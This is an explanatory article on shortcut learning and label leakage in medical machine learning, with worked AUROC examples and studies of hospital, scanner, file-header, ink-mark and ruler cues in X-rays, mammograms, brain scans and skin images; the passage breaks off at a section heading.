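# Shortcut cues in medical, legal and other real-world records, and how they inflate measured AI performance

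## How a cue in the records can stand in for skill

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to reach right answers by a rule that works on the data at hand but fails elsewhere. It is a particular problem with records that people and institutions keep for their own purposes, such as hospital files, X-ray archives and court judgments. Doctors, clerks and judges leave traces in these records of what they already knew or had decided. A model can score well by picking up those traces without doing the task the score is meant to measure. It may then fail on a new patient or an undecided case, where nobody has left the traces yet.

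Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary movements of the people around it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed this in 1907. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, Hans was right 89 percent of the time when his owner knew the answer and stood in view, and 6 percent when his owner did not know it.

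Comparable checks on software are still uncommon. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a review of 173 papers, concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcut learning.

### Labels, cues and leakage

The label is the recorded answer that a model should learn to give, such as "died in hospital" or "claim succeeded". In training, software adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers then compare outputs and labels on records held back from training. Medical studies usually report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing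 gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

A cue is any feature of a record that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the task should test. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) generalised the idea in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, arguing that shortcuts cause many seemingly unrelated failures. Their standard example is a network that recognises cows by the grass under them and misses a cow on a beach.

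Some cues should never have reached the model. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the label) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". What is legitimate depends on the prediction time, when somebody would use the model's output. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) spells out the condition. A model uses inputs *x* at time *t* to predict an outcome *y* that settles only at a later time *t* + Δ*t*. To avoid leakage, somebody must have observed every value in *x* by *t*, and no later event may have altered it. For example, a model that predicts sickness from the number of sick days breaks this rule.

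A cue can also mislead even when it is available at prediction time. Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients than another and its X-ray machine leaves a recognisable grain in the image. The hospital is then a confounder, a third factor that is associated with both the input and the label and so links them without any medical reason. A model could use the grain to predict which patients are sicker without learning anything about disease.

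### A worked example

In an invented dataset of 1,000 hospital admissions, the label is death in hospital, and 100 of the patients died. The electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's database of codes, orders, results and notes, includes a billing code for palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure. The code appears for 60 of the 100 patients who died and 9 of the 900 who survived. A simple model scores every patient with the code 1 and everyone else 0.

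Pairing each patient who died with each survivor makes 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of them that the model ranks correctly:

| Patient who died | Survivor | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | No code | 60 × 891 = 53,460 | 1 |
| Code | Code | 60 × 9 = 540 | ½ |
| No code | No code | 40 × 891 = 35,640 | ½ |
| No code | Code | 40 × 9 = 360 | 0 |

The credits add up to 71,550, and 71,550 / 90,000 = 0.795. For a yes-or-no score, a quicker way to get the same figure is to average the share of deaths with the code and the share of survivors without it: (0.60 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.795. Many readers would consider 0.795 a respectable score for a clinical model.

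On the morning of admission, when a doctor might want to know which patients are in danger, nobody has the code yet. All 1,000 patients score 0, so all 90,000 pairs tie and the AUROC is 0.5. If by the third day staff had recorded a palliative decision for 20 of the patients who would die and 3 of those who would live, the AUROC for that day would be (0.20 + 0.997) / 2, or about 0.60. The model's AUROC therefore depends on when the prediction is made, and the high figure comes from a time when the outcome is already known.

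In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They found an odds ratio of 98 between the palliative-care code and death in hospital, but hospitals finalise such codes only after discharge.

### Why a held-out test misses the cue

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to shuffle the records, train on one part and test on the other. If the invented patients are split in half this way, each half typically has 50 deaths, 30 of them with the code. One half has 4 of the 9 coded survivors and an AUROC of 0.796, and the other has 5 and an AUROC of 0.794. A researcher who trained on either half would get nearly the same score on the unseen patients and conclude that the model generalises.

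A random split guards against overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in the training records that do not recur. It does not guard against a cue like the palliative-care code, because the same clinicians and billing office enter that code in both the training and test records. Splitting by date does not help either if the office keeps assigning codes the same way. Ramadan and colleagues divided their admissions by date, and models given only diagnosis codes still reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on the test portion.

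In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched category. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test on pictures from the same source cannot distinguish these rules, however many pictures it contains.

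An internal test uses data from the same source as the training data, while an external test uses data from another source, such as a second hospital. An external test can expose a shortcut only if the cue is missing from the new data or means something different there. The model would score roughly the same 0.795 at a second hospital whose billing office also adds palliative-care codes after discharge. A test under the conditions of use, with only the information that exists at prediction time, exposes the model's reliance on the code.

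### Why training favours the easy cue

A model could learn both the cue and the medicine, but training tends to favour whichever is easier. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reports, in summarising the research, that when an easy feature is enough for correct classification, deep networks tend to learn it instead of the features that make the object what it is. Geirhos and colleagues trace this preference to the model's architecture, its training data, the measure of error that training reduces, and the procedure used to reduce it. The common procedures tend to produce simple functions, and the usual measure of error, cross-entropy, tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

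The invented patients show how that happens. Under cross-entropy, the training signal from each patient is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Before the model learns to use the code, its best prediction for every patient is the overall death rate of 0.10, so each death produces a signal of 0.90. Once it uses the code, its best prediction for the 69 patients with the code is 60/69, or 0.87, and the signal from each of the 60 deaths among them drops to 0.13. Blood pressure, age and laboratory results might have explained those deaths too, but little signal remains for the model to learn from them.

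The 40 deaths without a code still pull at 0.96, so a model with access to the whole record would go on to learn some real skill from them. A high score on real records therefore usually reflects both skill and the cue, and the score alone cannot show how much comes from each. A stronger cue leaves less room for skill. Geirhos and colleagues cite extreme cases in which a network based its decision on a single predictive pixel and ignored all other evidence.

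Adding more data of the same kind does little to prevent shortcuts, because the larger dataset usually repeats the relationship that made the cue useful. Geirhos and colleagues report that shortcut opportunities remain even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. Changing the architecture can help in particular cases. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filters across the whole image, so it could not have used the position shortcut with the stars and moons. But choosing that fix requires knowing beforehand which rule is wrong, and the training pictures don't provide that information.

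### Five ways a cue enters a record

Much of a record is written after the event that the model should predict, such as final diagnosis codes or a judge's account of the facts, which is written once the verdict is settled. Rosset and colleagues met this problem in business data while predicting which companies would buy IBM products. They had fixed the inputs at the end of 2006 and counted purchases after that date, but then they added text from the companies' websites, which was available only in its current form. A product name such as Websphere often appeared on a company's site because the company had already bought the product. The team deleted the obvious words by hand and accepted that subtler leakage might remain.

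Other entries are made before the outcome is recorded, but because someone already suspected it. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, gives two examples. A prominent model predicted high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs, and a commercial sepsis model from Epic included antibiotics among its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection, so the sepsis model may be repeating the doctor's judgement. Checking dates does not settle whether such an input is legitimate, because the order may well come before the prediction. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues for this reason that clinical models need more nuance than a "no time machine rule". An antibiotic order is a reasonable input if the hospital wants to predict which treated patients will get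 worse, but not if it wants a warning before its doctors notice anything.

Some cues come from the place or machine that produced a record and don't depend on anyone's judgment of the patient. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that could identify the hospital from details such as a metal token on the X-ray, then relied largely on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

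People who assemble a dataset can add cues that were not in the hospital records. The clearest examples come from two data-mining competitions in 2008, both won by a team from IBM Research and Tel Aviv University. In one, the KDD Cup, entrants had to find breast cancer in features computed from mammograms. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, noticed that the patients' identification numbers predicted cancer. The malignancy rate was 36 percent among the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 1 percent among the 414 with numbers between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7 percent among the 1,044 with numbers above 4,000,000. The pattern held in the test data. The team guessed that the organisers had merged patients from different institutions, but the organisers later explained that they had drawn on different time periods to collect more cancer cases.

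Deleting the patient ID numbers would not have removed the cue. Using only the spots that were not cancer, Perlich and colleagues tested whether the 117 image features could predict which range of ID numbers a patient belonged to. The features predicted the lowest range with an AUROC of 0.865 and the highest with an AUROC of 0.75. Any reasonable model could therefore infer a patient's group, and from the group the likelihood of cancer, so the team suspected that every entrant's score was too high.

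In the other competition, run by the INFORMS society, the task was to identify patients with pneumonia caught in hospital. The organisers removed the pneumonia codes from the records but nothing else. Patients whose only recorded condition was pneumonia were left with records marked as medical but listing no condition, and every such record in the test data was a positive case. Rosset and colleagues estimated that this trace alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.84. The runner-up scored 0.83. The winning entry scored 0.88, even when the team left out the feature they had built to use the trace, because their automatic software had apparently found it another way. A team that didn't know about the trace could have benefited from it in the same way.

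Less obvious choices have similar effects. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes datasets in which the records of sepsis patients stop when sepsis begins, while those of other patients run to discharge. A model can then predict the label from the time since admission, or from events typical of the last days of a stay, such as coming off a ventilator. Sometimes the label is calculated from the inputs. *Label leakage unmasked* (2026) examines autism-screening models that receive the answers to a questionnaire as inputs, where the label comes from adding up those same answers. Such a model learns the scoring rule rather than anything about autism.

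Finally, the wording of a test question can contain part of the answer. Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, studied models that outline a lesion in an image with the help of a short caption. For colonoscopy images, a template chose the word "small", "medium" or "large" based on the same reference outline that was later used to score the model. "Small" meant that the lesion covered less than 8 percent of the image, and "large" meant 30 percent or more. For chest X-rays, annotators wrote the captions and listed the affected lung zones. Keeping only the size word or the zone phrase preserved 84 to 98 percent of the improvement that the full caption brought over an empty one. Calling a polyp a "rock" in the caption did not reduce performance. In a clinic, nobody has the outline beforehand, because the model is supposed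 to produce it.

A single entry can get into the record in more than one of these ways. Doctors arrange palliative care because they expect a death, and the billing office finalises the palliative care code after the patient dies.

### Duplicates and memorised test items

Scores can also rise because the training data overlap with the test data. The same scan, or another scan of the same patient, may be in both sets. A language model trained on large amounts of web text may have been trained on a public exam together with its answers. The model then recalls a particular case, whereas a shortcut is a general rule that also works on cases that were not in the training data. Terminology varies: the scheme of Kapoor and Narayanan, as DataEval's *Data Leakage* summarises it, counts any failure to keep training and test data apart as leakage, so the term covers both duplicates and a billing code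 entered after the time of prediction. The two problems need different remedies, because removing repeated cases does not remove shortcut cues.

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, measured both problems in public collections of brain scans. In the most widely used collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images had a near-copy in the training data. The researchers could trace the patient for only 201 test images, and 95.5 percent of those had another image of the same patient in the training data. They then trained nine kinds of network and scored each with and without those 460 images. Leaving the images out raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, by 0.009 on average.

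The tumour scans and the tumour-free scans came from different sources, so Vangala and colleagues built a cue-only baseline, a model that receives the suspected cue and nothing else. In this case the cue was file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. The baseline told tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, against 0.989 for the best network. The networks never received those file properties, so the 0.959 measures how closely source and diagnosis go together in the collection and does not prove that the networks used the source. The result on duplicate scans is also limited, because the researchers trained for only twelve passes through the data, with random alterations to the images. They acknowledge that this may have been too little for the networks to memorise individual scans. With a different training schedule, the same duplicates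 might raise the score.

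## Hospital, scanner and data source as cues in medical images

Medical images carry traces of the place that produced them. Radiographers lay a metal letter beside the patient to mark left or right, and the style of letter varies between hospitals. Scanner manufacturers process the signal differently, which changes the image's contrast and sharpness. Archives store images with different resolutions, borders and degrees of compression. Portable machines, used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, may print their own text on the image. These traces predict a disease whenever it is more common in one place than in another, even though they have nothing to do with the disease itself.

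Software finds the traces easily. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The metal token that Geirhos and colleagues mention was one of the strongest signs, but the network could identify the source without it. The network's last layer divides each image into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 percent certainty.

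Cropping out the token would therefore leave the cue in place. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness are especially hard to remove, because disease also appears in an X-ray as differences in contrast.

### What the hospital alone is worth

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 patients to a dataset. The disease affects 50 percent of the patients at A and 5 percent at B. A model that detects only the hospital gives every patient at A a score of 1 and every patient at B a score of 0. Within each hospital, all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

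The pooled dataset has 550 patients with the disease, 500 of them at A, and 1,450 without it, 950 of them at B. The quick formula for a yes-or-no score gives (500/550 + 950/1,450) / 2, or about 0.78. Counting the pairs shows where the extra points come from:

| Patient with the disease | Patient without it | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A | At B | 500 × 950 = 475,000 | 1 |
| At A | At A | 500 × 500 = 250,000 | ½ |
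| At B | At B | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | ½ |
| At B | At A | 50 × 500 = 25,000 | 0 |

The model does no better than chance on pairs from the same hospital. Its whole advantage comes from pairs with one patient from each hospital, which make up 63 percent of the total. A doctor at hospital A never has to make that comparison. If the disease were equally common at both hospitals, the pooled score would also be 0.5.

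### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent of those from the NIH and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana. A rule that ranked images only by hospital reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

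A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the same pooled test, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Networks trained on only one hospital's images did about as well on that hospital's images, scoring 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH. Training on both did almost nothing to improve pneumonia detection at either hospital, although the pooled score was much higher.

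A rough calculation shows how much of the pooled score could come from identifying the hospital. At these prevalences, about three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test compare patients from different hospitals. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked about 98 percent of those pairs correctly, which is about the same as a rule that always ranked the Mount Sinai patient higher.

The jointly trained network scored 0.815 at Indiana, which had supplied no training images. This was well below its internal score of 0.931 but above the 0.725 and 0.756 that the single-hospital networks scored there. Pooling may therefore have produced a somewhat better model while making its internal score a poor guide to performance at other hospitals. The Indiana data are too limited to confirm this, because they include only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.815 runs from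 0.745 to 0.885.

The hospitals differed in many ways besides prevalence, so Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied prevalence alone. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 percent. Only its division between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
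|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The further apart the two hospitals were, the higher the internal score rose. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, because nothing else was deliberately changed. The fall at Indiana from 0.732 to 0.641 is less certain. The confidence intervals overlap, again because Indiana had so few cases.

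### Scanners and routines within one hospital

Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent against 32.8 percent), so a network could use the department as a cue for pneumonia. The researchers discovered only later, when they looked through the images by hand, that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed.

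Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3 percent of the X-rays showed a fracture. The team passed the images through a network that had learned from everyday photographs, then fitted simple classifiers to its output. The classifiers could predict all 20 variables that the team tried. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the scanner brand, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture.

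Hospital process variables alone, such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority, predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image brought no improvement. A doctor who strongly suspects a fracture orders the X-ray urgently, and the patient may go to a particular machine, so these variables reflect the doctor's earlier judgement.

To see whether the image model depended on these associations, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets in which patients with and without a fracture were increasingly alike. Each set had 207 images with a fracture and about as many without:

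| How the researchers chose the patients without a fracture | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar in age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar in all patient variables, including body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Similar in patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 |

The fractures were still visible in the last test set, so a model that detected them should have kept most of its score. The tested model's AUROC was 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is no better than guessing.

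Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, but its AUROC stayed at 0.99 after balancing. Although Badgeley's team had fewer variables for this comparison and could have missed a cue, the stable score suggests that the model detected fractures. The two models may differ because Badgeley's team shrank whole X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels for its own model and relied on features learned from photographs. Zech and colleagues warn that low resolution can erase signs of disease and make a model rely more on other features.

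The drop from 0.76 to 0.67 also has a different meaning from the drop to 0.52, because recent falls and low body weight are real risk factors for a fracture, whereas the choice of scanner is not. But the doctor already knows these risk factors, and combining the patient's history with a model output that partly reflects it counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a simple formula that treated the image score and the patient variables as independent evidence. It reached an AUROC of 0.84, while a model that learned from both together reached 0.86.

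Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes models trained on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of knee disease. The models predicted with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The researchers attribute this to confounders such as X-ray equipment and clinical site markers, and report that a model could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. They had little success eliminating such cues, because the models picked up others instead.

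No one expects a knee to show whether a patient eats refried beans, so the example demonstrates that accuracy alone cannot establish a medical discovery. Some of the cues may not have been technical, however, because diet varies with age, weight and region, and a knee X-ray may reveal some of these, just as models can read a patient's sex from an image.

### COVID-19 cases and controls from different sources

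The cue is strongest when every patient with the disease comes from one source and every patient without it from another. Recognising the source then gives an AUROC of 1.0. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that researchers had trained many recent COVID-19 models on this kind of data.

Researchers rebuilt a dataset whose positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, to see what a model would learn from it. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures in scientific publications and images from websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. A network trained on this mixture performed very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

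DeGrave and colleagues expected the Spanish data to be better for training because the positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region. But the 1,596 positive images came from a network of hospitals, while the 96,270 negative ones came from a single hospital and an earlier project. Networks trained on these data also did well on internal test images and poorly on images from elsewhere.

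The team then swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This moved the predictions toward the diagnosis associated with each marker's usual source, and had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. They also moved the collarbone region to the top edge of the image to imitate a difference in how the two sources positioned patients, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

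The poor external results might also have arisen because X-rays in publications tend to show obvious disease, whereas a patient with a positive laboratory test may have normal-looking lungs. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, but the gap remained. They also tried simpler models, which did no better.

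They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They measured a loss of half that performance on outside data. They inferred the rest of the claim because some cues, such as patient positioning, exist in both datasets and could also have supported the remaining half.

Zhang and colleagues compared this way of collecting data with a more careful one. They trained one network on COVIDx, a widely available open dataset, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. They tested both on data from the University of Wisconsin, from the Spanish project BIMCV and from MIDRC, a collection covering many institutions:

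| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | BIMCV | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing between the networks by their internal scores would have picked the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether COVIDx contained a cue by training detectors without any COVID-19 images. They randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves, changed the sharpness or contrast of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Such a detector should score about 0.5 on COVID-19 data unless the images of infected and uninfected patients differ in sharpness or contrast. On COVIDx, the sharpness detector scored 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. On the Wisconsin, BIMCV and MIDRC data, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56.

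BIMCV also supplied the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' problematic Spanish dataset, but the negatives came from elsewhere. This suggests the cue came largely from how they combined the collections. However, the detectors cover only contrast and sharpness, so a score near 0.5 does not rule out other cues.

Researchers developed many COVID-19 models during the pandemic, but very few performed well in real-world clinical tests, according to Zhang and colleagues, who cite Roberts and colleagues (2021) among others. That alone does not show how many failed because they relied on shortcut cues.

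### File headers in public mammography datasets

Recent checks have found the same weakness in datasets still in use. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) tested six public mammography datasets. Their simplest cue-only baseline received only an image's width, height, megapixel count and aspect ratio. They decided beforehand that an AUROC above 0.60 should halt a study until someone had investigated the data.

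In a dataset from King Abdulaziz University, the task was to separate mammograms that radiologists had rated normal from those they had rated suspicious. Image size alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.979 on a public copy and 1.0 on another. No size occurred in both groups. Both groups contained views of the whole breast, so the difference probably arose during export or cropping. Most networks receive images at a standard size, but after the researchers shrank everything to 224 by 224 pixels, four simple measures of texture and contrast still gave an AUROC of 0.847 on the public copy.

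The two-hospital calculation applies almost unchanged to the Chinese Mammography Database. In one part of the database, 563 of 1,107 breasts had a malignant tumour, and in the other, 753 of 765 did. A model that recognised only which part an image came from would score (753/1,316 + 544/556) / 2 = 0.775, the figure Toufah and colleagues report.

Toufah and colleagues then kept only the more balanced part of the dataset. It passed the checks on image size and texture, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.58, but a check they added later showed that a patient's serial number predicted malignancy with an AUROC of 0.993, because the file listed patients in long runs with the same diagnosis. A network that receives only the image cannot read this number directly. Perlich and colleagues showed that image features in the KDD Cup data revealed the range of a patient's number, but Toufah and colleagues did not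 test for such a link. Their result shows that a dataset can pass a few checks and still contain a cue that predicts the diagnosis, but it does not prove that image models trained on this dataset are unsound.

Image size appeared to be a weaker cue in other datasets. It scored 0.486 on INbreast and 0.573 on the available part of VinDr-Mammo, though the team ran no other check on either. On CBIS-DDSM, a collection of digitised films, it averaged 0.654 over repeated splits but stayed below 0.60 on the official splits for each type of lesion. Image size in that collection may partly reflect the breast itself, so it is a less clear-cut cue.

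Toufah and colleagues did not measure how much any of these cues raises a trained network's score. They work for a company that develops mammography software, and two of them have applied for a patent on checks of input data. They released their code and derived tables, and a reader with a copy of the data can repeat the size check in minutes.

### Brain scans whose tumour-free images share a source

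Vangala and colleagues predicted tumours from file properties in a brain-tumour collection that combines three older datasets. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, used visual similarity to trace the images in a newer release to these datasets. A single dataset, Br35H, supplied 391 of the 400 tumour-free test images and 1,229 of the 1,416 tumour-free images in the training folder. Most of the tumour images came from elsewhere.

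Asare fine-tuned six networks to distinguish three kinds of tumour and healthy brains, then blacked out parts of the test images. Removing the background lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points in most cases, while removing the brain lowered it to between 26 and 40 percent, where guessing gives 25. The fine-tuned networks therefore did not depend much on the background, although it did contain a cue. Simple classifiers trained on background-only images, using features from networks without fine-tuning, reached 84 to 89 percent accuracy.

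Vangala and colleagues had used methods that assign an importance to each part of the image, and estimated that about 28 percent of the evidence for a network's predictions lay outside the brain. Blacking out the background tests more directly whether a network needs it, but leaves the brain's contrast and sharpness unchanged, and those can also reveal the source. Asare could tell which of two datasets a tumour image came from with 82 to 86 percent accuracy using the networks' internal features, compared with 71 percent for always naming the larger dataset.

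One network, EfficientNetV2-M, may have associated the look of Br35H images with healthy brains. It classified every tumour-free test image correctly, so all 38 of its errors on Br35H images must have been on the 96 tumour images from that source, an error rate of 40 percent. It made only 1 error on the 305 tumour images from Figshare, a dataset that supplied no tumour-free scans. Wrong labels or images matched to the wrong source could also explain this pattern, and in some of the errors the network may have confused one kind of tumour with another.

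Results on outside data were mixed. Asare used a separately published collection, BDNeuro-MRI, after discarding 72 percent of its images as near-duplicates of the original collection. On the remaining 1,675 images, the network ViT-L/16 scored 95.0 percent, almost the same as on the internal test. MedSigLIP-448, which had previously been trained on medical images and text, fell from 95.4 to 77.6 percent. Both models had trained on the same scans, with the same link between source and diagnosis, so a cue that makes a shortcut possible does not determine how much a particular model will rely on it.

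### Other reasons for a lower score on outside data

A drop in performance at a new hospital is often the first sign of a shortcut, but it may instead be due to differences between the patients. In the pneumonia data, all the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients, while most of those from Mount Sinai came from inpatients who were too unstable to go to the radiology department. Mild disease is harder to see, so even a model that looked only at the lungs could score lower on outpatients.

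The labels may differ too. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the NIH or Indiana. They note that an external score can be higher than the internal one, for instance when the external dataset contains only clear-cut cases that a doctor selected and labelled by hand.

A score can also fall without any change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution. The first set, which also supplied the training data, ended in February 2021, and the second ran until January 2022. The AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, a difference that recognising the institution cannot explain.

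For this reason, experiments that changed only the link between cue and disease are stronger evidence that a model relies on the cue than a drop in performance on outside data. Zech's team varied the disease prevalence in data from two hospitals, and Badgeley's team balanced the test patients without changing the model.

A model can also score well on data from elsewhere by using a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets, so a shortcut based on either could still work in an external test. Cues that come from common medical practice are especially likely to work across hospitals. For example, doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the drain marks patients who already have a diagnosis in any hospital that uses one.

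## Marks, markers and devices in medical images

Clinicians put some of the cues into medical images. A dermatologist may draw on the skin next to a mole that a surgeon is going to remove, or hold a ruler against the mole to record its size. A doctor may treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which then shows on every X-ray until someone takes it out. These marks and objects reveal what a clinician already suspected or had treated.

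Such marks are easier to study than the contrast or grain that a scanner leaves, because they are visible and usually confined to one part of the image. Researchers can add a mark, cover it, or compare patients with and without it.

### Pen marks on moles

Surgeons often mark the skin with gentian violet, a violet ink, before an operation. They mostly operate on moles that look suspicious, so a mole with ink beside it is more likely than others to be a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

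*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes an experiment on a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network had learned from more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles with and without ink on the surrounding skin, then cropped the ink out by hand. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

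| Photographs | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Benign moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The moles were the same each time, so differences between patients cannot explain the change.

The AUROC fell much less because it depends only on the order of the scores. Ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, so most melanomas still ranked above most benign moles. But the device flags any mole whose score passes a fixed threshold, and the ink pushed many benign moles over it. In an archive where clinicians had inked mainly the melanomas, the same effect of ink on the scores would raise the AUROC.

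The researchers suspect that ink was common around the melanomas in the training images. Their experiment shows how the network reacts to ink, but not where it learned to do so. The network raised fewer false alarms on the cropped images than on the photographs without any ink, so removing the ink cannot fully explain the improvement from cropping. Cropping also removed the surrounding skin and made the mole fill more of the picture.

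### Rulers and scale bars

Clinicians are more likely to measure a mole that concerns them. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, cite a model that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the image contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside cancers. Higher scores for images with rulers do not prove that the model ignored the lesion, though a retelling in Physics World, *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, describes such a network as "actually" looking for the ruler.

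Winkler, Sies and colleagues later measured the effect of scale bars, the printed rulers that some dermoscopes add to the picture. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), they tested a commercial network, Moleanalyzer-pro, on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. They digitally added scale bars in six designs from different manufacturers, so that each mole appeared once without a bar and once with each design.

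Without a bar, the network wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 benign moles. Four designs significantly increased this number, to between 60 and all 107. No design significantly changed the number of melanomas detected, and only two significantly lowered the AUROC, to 0.520 and 0.848. At least two designs therefore caused many more false alarms without significantly lowering the AUROC, much as the ink had.

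The effect varied with the ruler's design, which suggests that the network did not simply treat any ruler as a sign of cancer. Some designs may have appeared beside melanomas in the training images, or the network may have handled unfamiliar lines badly. Only the first would be a shortcut learned from clinicians' habits, but either would be a problem in a clinic that uses one of those designs. Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of images meant for such a network unless developers have taken specific measures against the effect.

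### Chest drains and the patients who still need one

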